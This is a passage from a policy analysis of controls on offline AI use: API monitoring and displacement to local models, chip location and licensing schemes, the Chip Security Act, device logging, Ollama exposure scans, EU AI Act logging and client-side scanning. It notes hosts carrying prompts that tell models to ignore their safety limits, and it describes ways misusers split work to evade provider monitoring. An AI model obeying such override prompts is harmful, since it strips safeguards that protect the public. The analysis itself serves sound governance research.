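The 240 judgements about adversaries matter more here than the readiness ratings, but nobody re-rated them. The judgement that a provider's logs do not cover a model running elsewhere doesn't need a second rating, because it follows from how the logs work. It is much less certain whether thirteen or ten mechanisms are adequate against an unskilled user, and no experiment in the paper tests this.

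### Does open release make API monitoring pointless?

Sceptics of API monitoring argue that users can download a model to avoid being caught, or switch to one soon after being banned. Because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, they conclude that a ban does little to hinder a determined attacker.

Defenders of monitoring reply that it still covers the strongest models, the most convenient ways to access AI, and most users, but some of these claims are stronger than others.

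The claim about the strongest models holds, but each advantage is temporary. A new dangerous ability is likely to appear first in a hosted model, where the provider can watch for misuse. Some months later an open-weight model may have it too, as happened with building complete cyberattacks. Monitoring gives defenders those months to repair software and prepare. It is of little use for preventing misuse that last year's models could already assist.

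There is more evidence that people misuse hosted models because they are convenient. Hosted models require an account but no expensive hardware, and the people OpenAI caught seem to have valued this. The Cambodian scammers mainly needed persuasive text, and the accounts in the campaign about tariffs produced short comments and cartoons. Small open-weight models could probably have done much of the writing. The users in the tariff campaign hid their location but still sent their prompts to a company that could read them.

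A company's threat reports can only describe people who used its service. They show that some malicious users stay on hosted models even when alternatives exist, but they cannot show what share do, because anyone who went straight to a local model is missing from the data.

Most users plausibly rely on hosted models, but nobody can count the people running models offline. The share of users on hosted models also matters less than it seems. If the few dangerous users switch to offline models while nearly all the harmless ones stay, a provider could monitor 99% of use and still miss most of the harm.

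A provider's coverage is therefore less important than displacement, meaning how many misusers move from hosted to local models and how much they can still do there. A small calculation helps. Suppose a provider bans a group of people. Some share of them, d, moves to local models, where they can still do a share k of the harm they would otherwise have done. If the rest stop, then

share of that group's harm prevented = 1 − d × k

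If half of banned users move to offline models and keep 80% of their effectiveness, the bans prevent 60% of the harm. If 90% move and keep 90%, the bans prevent only 19%. Monitoring this group is pointless only if both percentages are close to 100. How much effectiveness users keep will also depend on the task. It may already be high for writing scam messages, but it should be lower for a long cyberattack that needs the strongest available model. Bans prevent less harm than these calculations suggest when people return with new accounts, and they do nothing about people who never used a hosted model.

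Published evidence on displacement is thin. OpenAI reported that the returning Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for a different, video-making model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. This shows that they can switch tools, but not that they leave a provider after a ban. The other model may also be hosted, in which case its provider can monitor its use too.

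Attackers may move only part of their work offline, using a local model for the most incriminating steps and a hosted one for everything else. The provider would then see only the innocent-looking requests. Its logs could still help an investigator who already had a suspect, but its classifiers would have less evidence for detecting misuse.

A provider's own records don't show what banned users do after they leave, so that evidence would have to come from people who encounter them later. Police who seize a computer can see which models are on it and when the owner installed them. Security firms that follow a hacking group for years can compare its work before and after a ban. If providers shared the dates of their bans, researchers could check whether each group stopped, opened new accounts, moved to another hosted service or switched to a local model, and whether its attacks became fewer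 or cruder.

Download figures would be weaker evidence. A jump in downloads of unrestricted models after a provider tightened its rules would be suggestive, but most of the people downloading them might be customers who want privacy. The best-documented objections to Anthropic's retention rule for Fable 5, for example, came from banks, hospitals and law firms.

If most serious groups switched to local models and stayed about as effective, sceptics of API monitoring would be right about the tasks those groups perform. If most kept opening new accounts on hosted services, or became noticeably less effective after leaving them, API monitoring would be quite valuable even with capable open-weight models available to everyone.

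## Controls built into AI chips

When someone runs a downloaded model offline, no company keeps an account record, but the model still runs on a chip. On-chip governance would use that chip, or the firmware that starts and runs it, to report or restrict how the chip is used. Most of the proposals began as ways to enforce US export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. Their designers mainly wanted to find smuggled data-centre hardware, and graphics cards in people's homes were a minor concern.

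*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that much of the necessary technology is already on sale, citing three precedents. Security hardware in the iPhone stops people installing unauthorised applications. Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. Many multiplayer games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating.

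All three work at scale, but a downloaded model would be harder to control. Google owns the machines it checks, so nobody involved wants the check to fail. A game company can turn away a player whose machine fails. The iPhone and locked game consoles are the closest comparisons, because their restrictions apply to the device's owner and do not need a server to approve each use. But Apple designs the phone, its operating system and its app store as one closed product, and most owners do not want to change it. A desktop computer with a graphics card will run almost any program its owner chooses.

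### Checking where a chip is

The proposal closest to becoming law is location verification. It relies on a ping, a short signal that one computer sends to another and the other returns. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a network of "landmark" servers in data centres around the world, which would send pings to AI chips and time the replies. The reply includes proof of the chip's identity, so that another machine cannot simply answer for it. The time then sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

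maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a buyer has registered a chip at a data centre in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in nearby Singapore receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after contacting it. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so the chip is at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly, so the realistic limit is 400 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip is not there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

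A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,500 km, an area that includes both Malaysia and most of China. Network congestion could delay a reply from the building next door by that much. An investigator can therefore clear a chip of suspicion if its reply is fast, but can treat a slow reply only as a reason to look further.

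Satellite positioning would be more precise than timing, but its signals often cannot get through data centre walls and are easier to fake. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that timing is precise enough for export controls. It estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

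### What location checks could achieve

The fullest recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It finds pings and physical inspections the most feasible, ahead of other electronic ways of locating chips, inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail in chips for checking. Pings also scale better than physical inspections, because inspectors have to travel to each site.

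CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up the leads it produces. A third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, would run the servers so that chip sellers would not be checking their own customers. A single body would also keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Before imposing any of this, BIS would give companies a period to test their preferred methods.

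The system might have helped in a smuggling case that CNAS describes in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors. The chips then went to China. One inspection could not catch this, but regular pings would have shown that the chips had stopped responding from Malaysia. The chips would already have been gone, but investigators would have had a date, a buyer and a reseller to start from. CNAS notes that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes days at most to create, while investigators may need years to expose one.

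CSET concludes that location checks would generate leads and impose costs on smugglers, at a price it calls "feasible but non-trivial". It also warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the checks' significant shortcomings. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart reliably. Well-resourced adversaries may also be able to make a chip appear to be in a permitted location. A chip's location also does not identify its user, who may be renting it from another country.

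### Reporting what a chip is doing

Other proposals would have the chip report on its work. Remote attestation normally verifies the software on a machine, but CNAS would extend it to particular workloads. A company might claim that a training run used a certain amount of computation or a certain dataset. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the machine's other software cannot read or alter, would produce evidence for the claim. A regulator could check that evidence without seeing the data. The chip would only report, and the law would determine what happened to a company that failed the check.

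Chip-based reporting suits large training runs, because they occupy many chips for a long time and the companies behind them often want to show that they are complying. Someone running a finished model at home has no reason to prove anything to anyone. If a chip sends no report, a regulator cannot tell whether its owner is hiding something or has switched the computer off.

CNAS also describes a limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed. The exporter would set the limit, and the chips would not have to send reports to anyone. This would make it hard to build a training cluster from exported or smuggled chips, but it would not affect smaller jobs, such as running a model that fits on a single card.

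### Licences that run out

An operating licence goes further, because it can stop the chip. In the design CNAS put forward in January 2024, a security module on each data-centre chip would check for a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and would block the chip if the key had expired. An authority could refuse renewal if it learned that the owner had obtained the chip illegally, or if the owner refused to take part in a required check. The module could also require up-to-date firmware, so that owners had to install security fixes.

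A licence can be renewed without a network connection. In what CNAS calls offline licensing, each licence covers a fixed amount of work. The chip counts its operations, and when the allowance is used up, it slows down or turns off until the owner supplies a new licence. Of the proposals in this group, this one best suits a disconnected machine. The owner can stay offline for as long as the allowance lasts, but must eventually get another licence from the issuer.

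Counting a chip's operations does not show what they are used for. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 30 billion parameters, all of them active, needs about 60 billion operations per token. A licence for 10^18 operations would cover about 17 million tokens, whether they were children's stories or malicious code. A gaming card performing 100 trillion operations a second would use up the same licence in under three hours of heavy play. An allowance large enough for someone who plays every evening would therefore also let a criminal generate more text than one person could read.

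A regulator could instead decide who gets licences, and under what conditions. This would mean registering the owners of graphics cards, a much larger step than tracking exports. A bill planned by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, would move in that direction. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says he intends to introduce it in 2027. The bill would require licences to operate advanced chips, and a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect.

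### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design is "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees," which James Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2025. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which would monitor the chip's work and check it against a set of rules. The rules could be changed later, for instance if several governments agreed on a new limit for training runs. Depending on the rule, the second processor might produce a signed report for outsiders or stop the job.

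In principle such a rule could apply to inference, for example by allowing a chip to run only approved models. This might be tolerable on a rack of specialised AI chips, but on a home computer it would mean that someone other than the owner decides which programs the graphics card can run. Students, researchers and small developers write new programs for these cards every day. The proposal by Petrie and colleagues is a research design intended for large AI accelerators.

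| Proposal | What the hardware measures | Who receives the result | What follows | Effect on a downloaded model run offline on one card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location ping | Time taken to reply | Server operator, then the regulator | Possible inspection | None |
| Workload attestation | Software, computation or data used | Regulator or other verifier | Depends on the law | None unless the user sends a report |
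| Bandwidth limit | Fast links between chips | Nobody | Large clusters do not work efficiently | None |
| Metered licence | Operations performed | The chip itself, with the issuer involved at renewal | Chip slows or stops | Could stop all work on the card, harmful or not |
| Flexible guarantees | Whatever the current rule needs | Second processor, and outsiders if the rule requires it | Report or refusal | Could restrict models, if consumer cards had the hardware |

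### The Chip Security Act

Only location checks are close to becoming a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual US defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

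On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not published the combined text, so the Act's wording could still change. Both chambers still had to pass the final bill, but the Act's chances are good because they have passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

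The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. If the defence bill became law in December 2026, the requirement could come as late as December 2027. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition that allows periodic audits at the buyer's approved site instead of a ping, and objects that inspections should come at random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal training but is right about the text, because the word "periodic" would permit visits that the owner can predict.

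The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, presents the audit option as protection for "air-gapped" data centres, which operators keep off the internet. A chip in such a data centre could comply with the law without ever answering a ping. An inspector would confirm that the chip was there but would learn nothing about the models it had run.

As introduced, the bill covers chips and computers in two export categories, 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. These categories consist mainly of high-performance AI hardware, but they don't completely separate data-centre products from consumer ones. CNAS notes that since October 2023 US exporters have needed permission to send certain consumer graphics cards abroad. The Act could therefore cover a powerful gaming card shipped overseas, depending on the final definition, but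 it would not cover the same card if it were sold and kept in the United States.

### The dispute over feasibility

For most of the bill's history, its opponents argued that the technology was not ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that the reaction of Nvidia's own representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

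Less than three weeks later, on November 30, Nvidia announced that cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips, known as neoclouds, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. This free software, introduced in 2025, lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) adds that the records are used in BIS audits and that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

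That makes it hard to call location checks infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate. It is less clear how well they work against customers who do not. Nvidia has not published a start date for the requirement or announced what happens to firms that refuse. Voltgrid News also reports that the tool relies on signed self-reporting, which works only on Nvidia's two latest generations of data-centre hardware, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older chips, including many that smugglers have already moved, would need a different method.

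Some critics also object that a chip's location does not show how it is used, a problem that better software would not solve. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects location data to show how people use chips. It is weaker against the bill's narrower purpose, which Senator Elizabeth Warren described at the December 3 hearing as learning which country each exported chip goes to.

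### Kill switches and China's reaction

Nvidia has objected most strongly in public to remote control, which it treats as separate from location software. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. Reber argued that any such mechanism would be a permanent weakness, because hackers and hostile states would try to take it over, and that hospitals and other essential services depend on the same hardware. He accepted software that helps customers monitor their own machines, as long as they know about it and choose to use it.

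He also recalled the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It had a built-in way for officials to read private data, and researchers soon found security flaws in it. CNAS, which favours hardware controls, also cites it as an example of what to avoid. CNAS maintains that a well-designed mechanism needs no secret monitoring, because the user would know exactly what the chip reports. That answers the objection to spyware but not the objection to kill switches, since a licence that someone else can decline to renew has much the same effect as a kill switch, however openly the manufacturer describes it.

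The Chip Security Act avoids this argument. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The law would therefore provide information about exported chips without disabling them. Expiring licences and programmable rules would need separate legislation.

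On July 31, 2025, before Congress had passed any legislation on chip tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator referred to American calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese authorities later discouraged local companies from buying the H20. They had other reasons to do so, including a wish to promote Chinese chips, so fear of tracking may not have driven the decision. But the episode does show a risk that engineering estimates leave out. A control works only on chips that people buy, and buyers who distrust it can look for a supplier whose chips don't have it.

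### Home computers and chips already sold

The scope of these proposals matters more than their technical quality for governing offline use. The Chip Security Act applies to exports and to transfers abroad. Nvidia's new rule applies to foreign companies that rent out data-centre chips. CNAS recommended that licences and verification should mainly cover data-centre hardware, and said that limited mechanisms on consumer cards might be useful if those cards came under export controls. It preferred that manufacturers make the two kinds of chip more different, so that consumer cards would not need controls.

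These controls do not apply to a small open-weight model running on a gaming card in its owner's home country. The largest open-weight models are a partial exception, since they need either a great many consumer cards or data-centre hardware. If the data-centre hardware was exported, a location check could confirm which country it is in, but the Act would not apply to hardware that a company bought in its own country.

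Chips already in use are another gap. The March version of the Act would cover an older chip when someone re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, but not while it stays with the same owner. Some controls could be added through software, and CNAS suggested firmware updates as a first step for exported chips. But an update helps only if the owner installs it, and someone already running a local model has little reason to install a restrictive one. Controls that need new hardware would spread only as fast as people replace their machines.

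Meanwhile, the old cards become more useful as small models improve. CNAS, a think tank, made a related argument that as chips and algorithms improve, developing a model with a particular dangerous ability takes less hardware, so export controls have to cover more and more products to achieve the same purpose. It therefore argued for precise mechanisms instead of blanket bans. The same trend is a problem for governing offline use, because a hardware rule aimed at a fixed level of ability would have to move steadily from data centres towards ordinary computers.

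Even if every card had a control, it could not distinguish the security tester with the login page from the intruder. If both lived in the same city and ran the same model, a ping would locate both correctly and a metered licence would charge them equally. To tell them apart, the hardware would have to examine the text and infer the user's likely purpose.

### Whether the hardware can withstand its owner

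These proposals also assume that the protected part of a chip stays protected. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in the leading manufacturers' hardware enclaves and attestation systems. The manufacturers have fixed many of these weaknesses with updates, but Intel and AMD have often replied that their products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access to the machine.

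That is a reasonable answer for a cloud company, which keeps its servers behind locked doors and wants to protect its customers from one another. It does not help a regulator whose adversary is the chip's owner. CNAS acknowledged in 2024 that commercial versions of the technology are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build that protection.

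As an interim measure, CNAS proposed tamper-evident chips, on which any interference leaves a permanent mark, so an inspector could later tell that somebody had opened the device. This might work well in a few hundred large data centres, particularly with a register of who owns which chips. Nobody is going to inspect every gaming computer, so consumer cards would have to resist tampering without inspections for as long as people used them.

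### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what people do with consumer graphics cards. In early 2021 gaming cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network then paid participants for solving computational puzzles. Nvidia added a limiter that detected this kind of mining and cut its speed by about half, leaving games unaffected. The company wanted more cards to reach gamers, but it also had a commercial interest, since it launched a separate line of processors for miners on the same day. A spokesman said that the chip, its firmware and its driver worked together to prevent the limiter's removal.

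| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia launches the GeForce RTX 3060, the first card with the limiter |
| March 2021 | Nvidia mistakenly publishes a test driver that lifts the limit in some set-ups, then withdraws it |
| May 2021 | Nvidia extends the limiter to new RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, leaving those already sold unchanged |
| August 2021 | Mining software reaches about 70% of full speed on limited cards |
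| May 2022 | Mining software restores full speed |
| September 2022 | Ethereum abandons mining altogether |

The limiter partly worked for a little over 14 months. It had some value during that time, because miners who bought the restricted cards earned less from them while Ethereum's price was near its peak. It is harder to tell whether gamers benefited. Cards stayed expensive throughout 2021, but factories could not make enough of them anyway, and nobody can observe what prices would have been without the limiter. New software then restored full speed for everyone who downloaded it, a clear case of the break-once problem.

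Nvidia could limit Ethereum mining on its consumer cards more easily than a regulator could limit harmful uses of AI. Ethereum mining repeated one particular calculation, which Nvidia could slow without knowing why anyone was running it. Harmful and harmless requests to a language model use the same calculations, so a limiter on consumer cards would have to slow all use of such models or none. Slower speeds would also deter AI users less than miners. Halving a miner's speed halves their income and may make the card a bad purchase, while someone using a local model to examine a login page would only wait twice as long for the answer.

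## Logging use on the user's own device

A chip can count operations but cannot record their purpose. The software on the same computer handles the user's words, so it could record the text of the question about the login page. Four kinds of log are possible without a provider.

| Where the log is kept | What it can contain | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Application that runs the model | Conversations, models used, times | The user |
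| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, sometimes images of the screen | Whoever administers the machine |
| Employer's security software | Programs, files and network connections, sometimes typed text | The employer's IT staff |
| Server of an organisation that runs the model for its staff | Account, prompt, answer, time | The organisation's administrators |

Programs that run models locally already keep records, mostly so users can return to earlier conversations. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, installed three of these programs on clean Windows and Linux systems and examined what they left on disk and in memory. The traces included prompts in plain text and detailed records of which models had run. Police who seized the intruder's computer might therefore be able to read the question about the login page word for word.

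LM Studio and Ollama keep their data in standard folders, but llama.cpp, the open-source engine inside both, has no standard location, so an investigator has to search for its files. Murtuza assumed that investigators had legal access to the whole machine and that the suspect used no advanced countermeasures, such as full-disk encryption. The assumption about encryption is generous, because many new laptops encrypt their disks by default.

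These records can help identify a culprit afterwards, but they alert nobody while the misuse is happening. The user can also delete them. A law could require local AI programs to keep a permanent log, but anyone can modify open-source software, so the break-once problem would apply.

An operating system can record activity in every program, though usually in less detail than a program's own logs. Microsoft's Recall, a feature of some Windows 11 computers, is more intrusive because it regularly saves images of the screen so that users can search their past activity. The images stay on the device. Microsoft originally planned to turn Recall on by default, but in 2024, after security researchers objected, it made the feature opt-in.

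### Work laptops, company servers and private computers

On a managed work laptop, the employer administers the operating system, and an employee without administrator rights usually cannot switch off the employer's security software. That software can send records to a central server as events happen, so the employer still has them if the employee later deletes a conversation. A typical record would show that LM Studio ran for two hours, but not what the employee asked. To get the text, the employer would need more intrusive tools that capture typing or the screen.

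A company can also run an open-weight model on its own server. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* points out that this makes the company responsible for monitoring use, which a hosted service might otherwise do. Staff have to log in, so the server can record accounts, prompts and answers much as a commercial provider would. Like Anthropic's alerts to its customers, such a log is a poor check on the company itself, because the company's administrators can alter or stop it.

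The owner of a private computer is usually its user, its administrator and the only person who reads its logs. The model's developer can do little from a distance. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that only 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face came with an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may and may not do. Even where such a policy is legally enforceable, developers often have no practical way to detect violations.

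Device logs are therefore likely to cover legitimate users better than intruders. When a security tester examines the login page on a work laptop, the employer controls the record, but an intruder working at home is the only person who controls theirs.

Employers' records have gaps too, because staff use AI without permission. In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG that covered 47 countries, almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading company information to public tools like ChatGPT. A company may be able to detect these uploads in its network traffic. Research on unapproved local models is much scarcer. Murtuza presents a hypothetical scenario for investigators in which an employee summarises confidential documents with a local model because it leaves no network traces. An employer who suspected this could search work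 laptops for model files, which are large and have a recognisable format.

### Counting servers from outside

Researchers can count some self-hosted models without anyone's cooperation, because their owners have left them open to the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but some common ways of installing it make it reachable from other computers, and it has no built-in password check.

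Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned for such servers daily from February 14, 2025 to February 13, 2026, missing three days because of technical failures. They tried every public address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, on the port (a numbered channel) that Ollama uses by default. When a server answered, they requested its software version and list of models but sent no prompts.

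They found 10,473 exposed servers on the first day and 16,059 on the last. Over the year, 152,137 different addresses answered. The yearly total is much larger because about 6% of addresses were replaced each day. More than a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and half appeared on no more than five. One server can also have several addresses over a year, so the total is not a count of machines.

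The same caution applies to a larger figure from the security company SentinelOne. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity.

Daily counts, however, are too low even for exposed servers, because they miss those that don't use the default port. Censys scans every port, and its earlier count, *Ollama Drama*, found 10,600 servers, more than a quarter of them on other ports. If the same share applied on the last day of Xu and colleagues' scan, at least 21,400 servers would have been exposed.

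Many of these machines are not in homes. Xu and colleagues could classify 43% of the addresses by their registered names, and 57% of those belonged to cloud and hosting companies. SentinelLABS, using a different method, put 32% of hosts on telecom and residential networks and another 32% with the largest cloud companies. It could not classify between 16% and 19% of hosts, depending on the method. Location affects enforcement because a cloud company can warn a customer or shut down a server, while nobody has comparable power over a computer in a private house.

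The scans give a rare view of which models people install, but they don't show what anyone asked those models. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size in SentinelLABS's data, and 72% of the compressed formats it recorded used 4 bits per parameter, which suits ordinary graphics cards. At least 201 hosts had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety limits.

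A disconnected machine never appears in these counts, because a scanner sends a message and waits for a reply. Most connected home computers do not appear either, because home routers generally block unexpected messages from outside and Ollama ignores them by default. The scans therefore count servers that somebody exposed, often by mistake, and cannot be used to estimate how many people run models privately.

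### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some organisations to keep logs even if their systems run offline. The duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those built into products subject to EU safety law and those used in sensitive fields, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.

The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider is whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation or person using it.

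| Article | Who must act | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |

Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs that help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor how it operates. It does not generally require a record of every prompt. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

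*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from the way people and AI work together. For example, a recruitment system's log might show that a manager accepted the system's ranking of candidates, but not whether the manager had read any of the applications.

Using an open-source system does not remove these duties. The marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not if they are high-risk. A separate exemption excuses developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation. Cooley notes that these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Neither duty involves monitoring what users do.

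Suppose a company builds a tool on an open-weight model to rank job applicants, and runs it on an offline server. The company would probably be both the provider and the deployer. It would have to build in logging and keep the logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires it to tell the applicants that it is using the system. If it used a similar tool on its own employees, it would have to inform them and their representatives first.

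None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive fields, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. A system already in use by the start date that applies to it is covered only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

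The duties do not apply to private individuals, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. An intruder who breaks into websites for money might not be excluded. But a general-purpose model answering questions about a login page is not normally a high-risk system, so neither the intruder nor the security tester's employer would have to log the conversation.

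The new enforcement powers are also designed for organisations. For the systems it supervises directly, the Commission's AI Office can inspect an operator's business premises, impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, and order the operator to retain data. These powers are a serious threat to a company that can be located and fined, but they give the Office no way to find an unknown person running a model on a laptop.

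The Act's newest prohibition makes a similar distinction. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. The regulation's introductory text suggests that providers who keep control of a system, for instance by offering it through a website, could track and report misuse. For open-source releases, it calls only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the system was distributed. Making such images privately at home may still be a crime, but that is a matter for national criminal law.

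### Client-side scanning

Governments and companies have already considered inspecting private content on people's own devices to find images of child sexual abuse. In client-side scanning, software on a phone or computer checks content before the user sends or uploads it.

In August 2021, Apple announced a system in which an iPhone would compute a digital fingerprint of each photo about to be uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, and compare it with fingerprints of known child abuse images. Apple would be able to examine the matches only after an account had about 30. An employee would then check the images and, if they were illegal, report the account to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

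The child-protection case for this is strong. Each image records the abuse of a real child, and victims are harmed again when people share it. Companies that scan content on their servers find many such images. Google made more than a million reports to the clearinghouse in 2023, while Apple, which scanned far less, made 267. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, prevents companies from scanning messages on their servers. Matching on the device would preserve some detection without giving the company access to everyone's photos.

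In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), fourteen security researchers argued against scanning content on users' devices. They worried mainly that a system built to search for one kind of content could later search for others. A government could demand additions to the list of targeted content, and users could not check what was on it. The scanner would also give attackers a new target on every device. Within two weeks of Apple announcing its scanner, researchers had produced unrelated images with matching fingerprints, although Apple said that further checks would catch such cases.

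Apple delayed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later said that scanning privately stored data would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands for broader surveillance. It kept a feature that detects nudity on children's devices and warns the child but reports nothing to Apple.

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging and hosting services to search for child sexual abuse material. The law would have covered encrypted services, which in practice would have required scanning on users' devices. The European Parliament's position of November 2023 excluded end-to-end encrypted messages and limited orders to people or groups under suspicion. In November 2025 the member states dropped compulsory scanning from their negotiating position but supported a permanent legal basis for companies to scan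 voluntarily.

Compulsory logging of offline AI use would go further than either plan, because neither would have inspected files that never left the device. Apple would have checked only photos being uploaded to its servers, and the Commission's proposal concerned online services. A scanner also cannot alert anyone if the computer it runs on stays offline.

Prompts are harder to judge than known images because there is no agreed list of forbidden questions. If a million people each sent 20 harmless prompts a day to local models, and a scanner wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 of them, it would produce 2,000 false alarms a day. Somebody would have to read private conversations to clear them.

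Some of those conversations would be confidential for good reason. Hospitals have used local models to remove patients' names from radiology reports, and Sokhansanj notes that lawyers worry a cloud provider's logs could expose client communications or cause them to lose legal privilege. A compulsory log would create the same kind of record on the computers of people who had chosen a local model to avoid it.

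## How long copy protection has held

A compulsory log, an expiring chip licence or a built-in content filter would have to keep working on a computer whose owner might want to remove it. Publishers of software, music, films and games have had this problem for more than forty years.

Software companies were among the first to try copy protection. In the 1980s they tied programs to a plug-in device, a specially made disk or the particular mix of parts in a customer's computer. Ross Anderson's *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter from the 2020 edition of his security textbook, describes how hobbyists removed these checks for fun and competed to release unprotected copies first. Paying customers often got those copies too, because the copies were easier to back up and often more reliable. Most publishers of mass-market programs eventually gave up on technical protection.

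Weak copy protection worked on people who weren't trying to defeat it. In 1981 Anderson worked for a company that sold stock-control systems to shops. Every few months the program displayed a fault message with a code, and the customer had to phone for a password, which let the company check whether the caller had a licence. Anyone who understood the trick could easily have got round it, but the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who phoned as instructed.

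### The darknet argument

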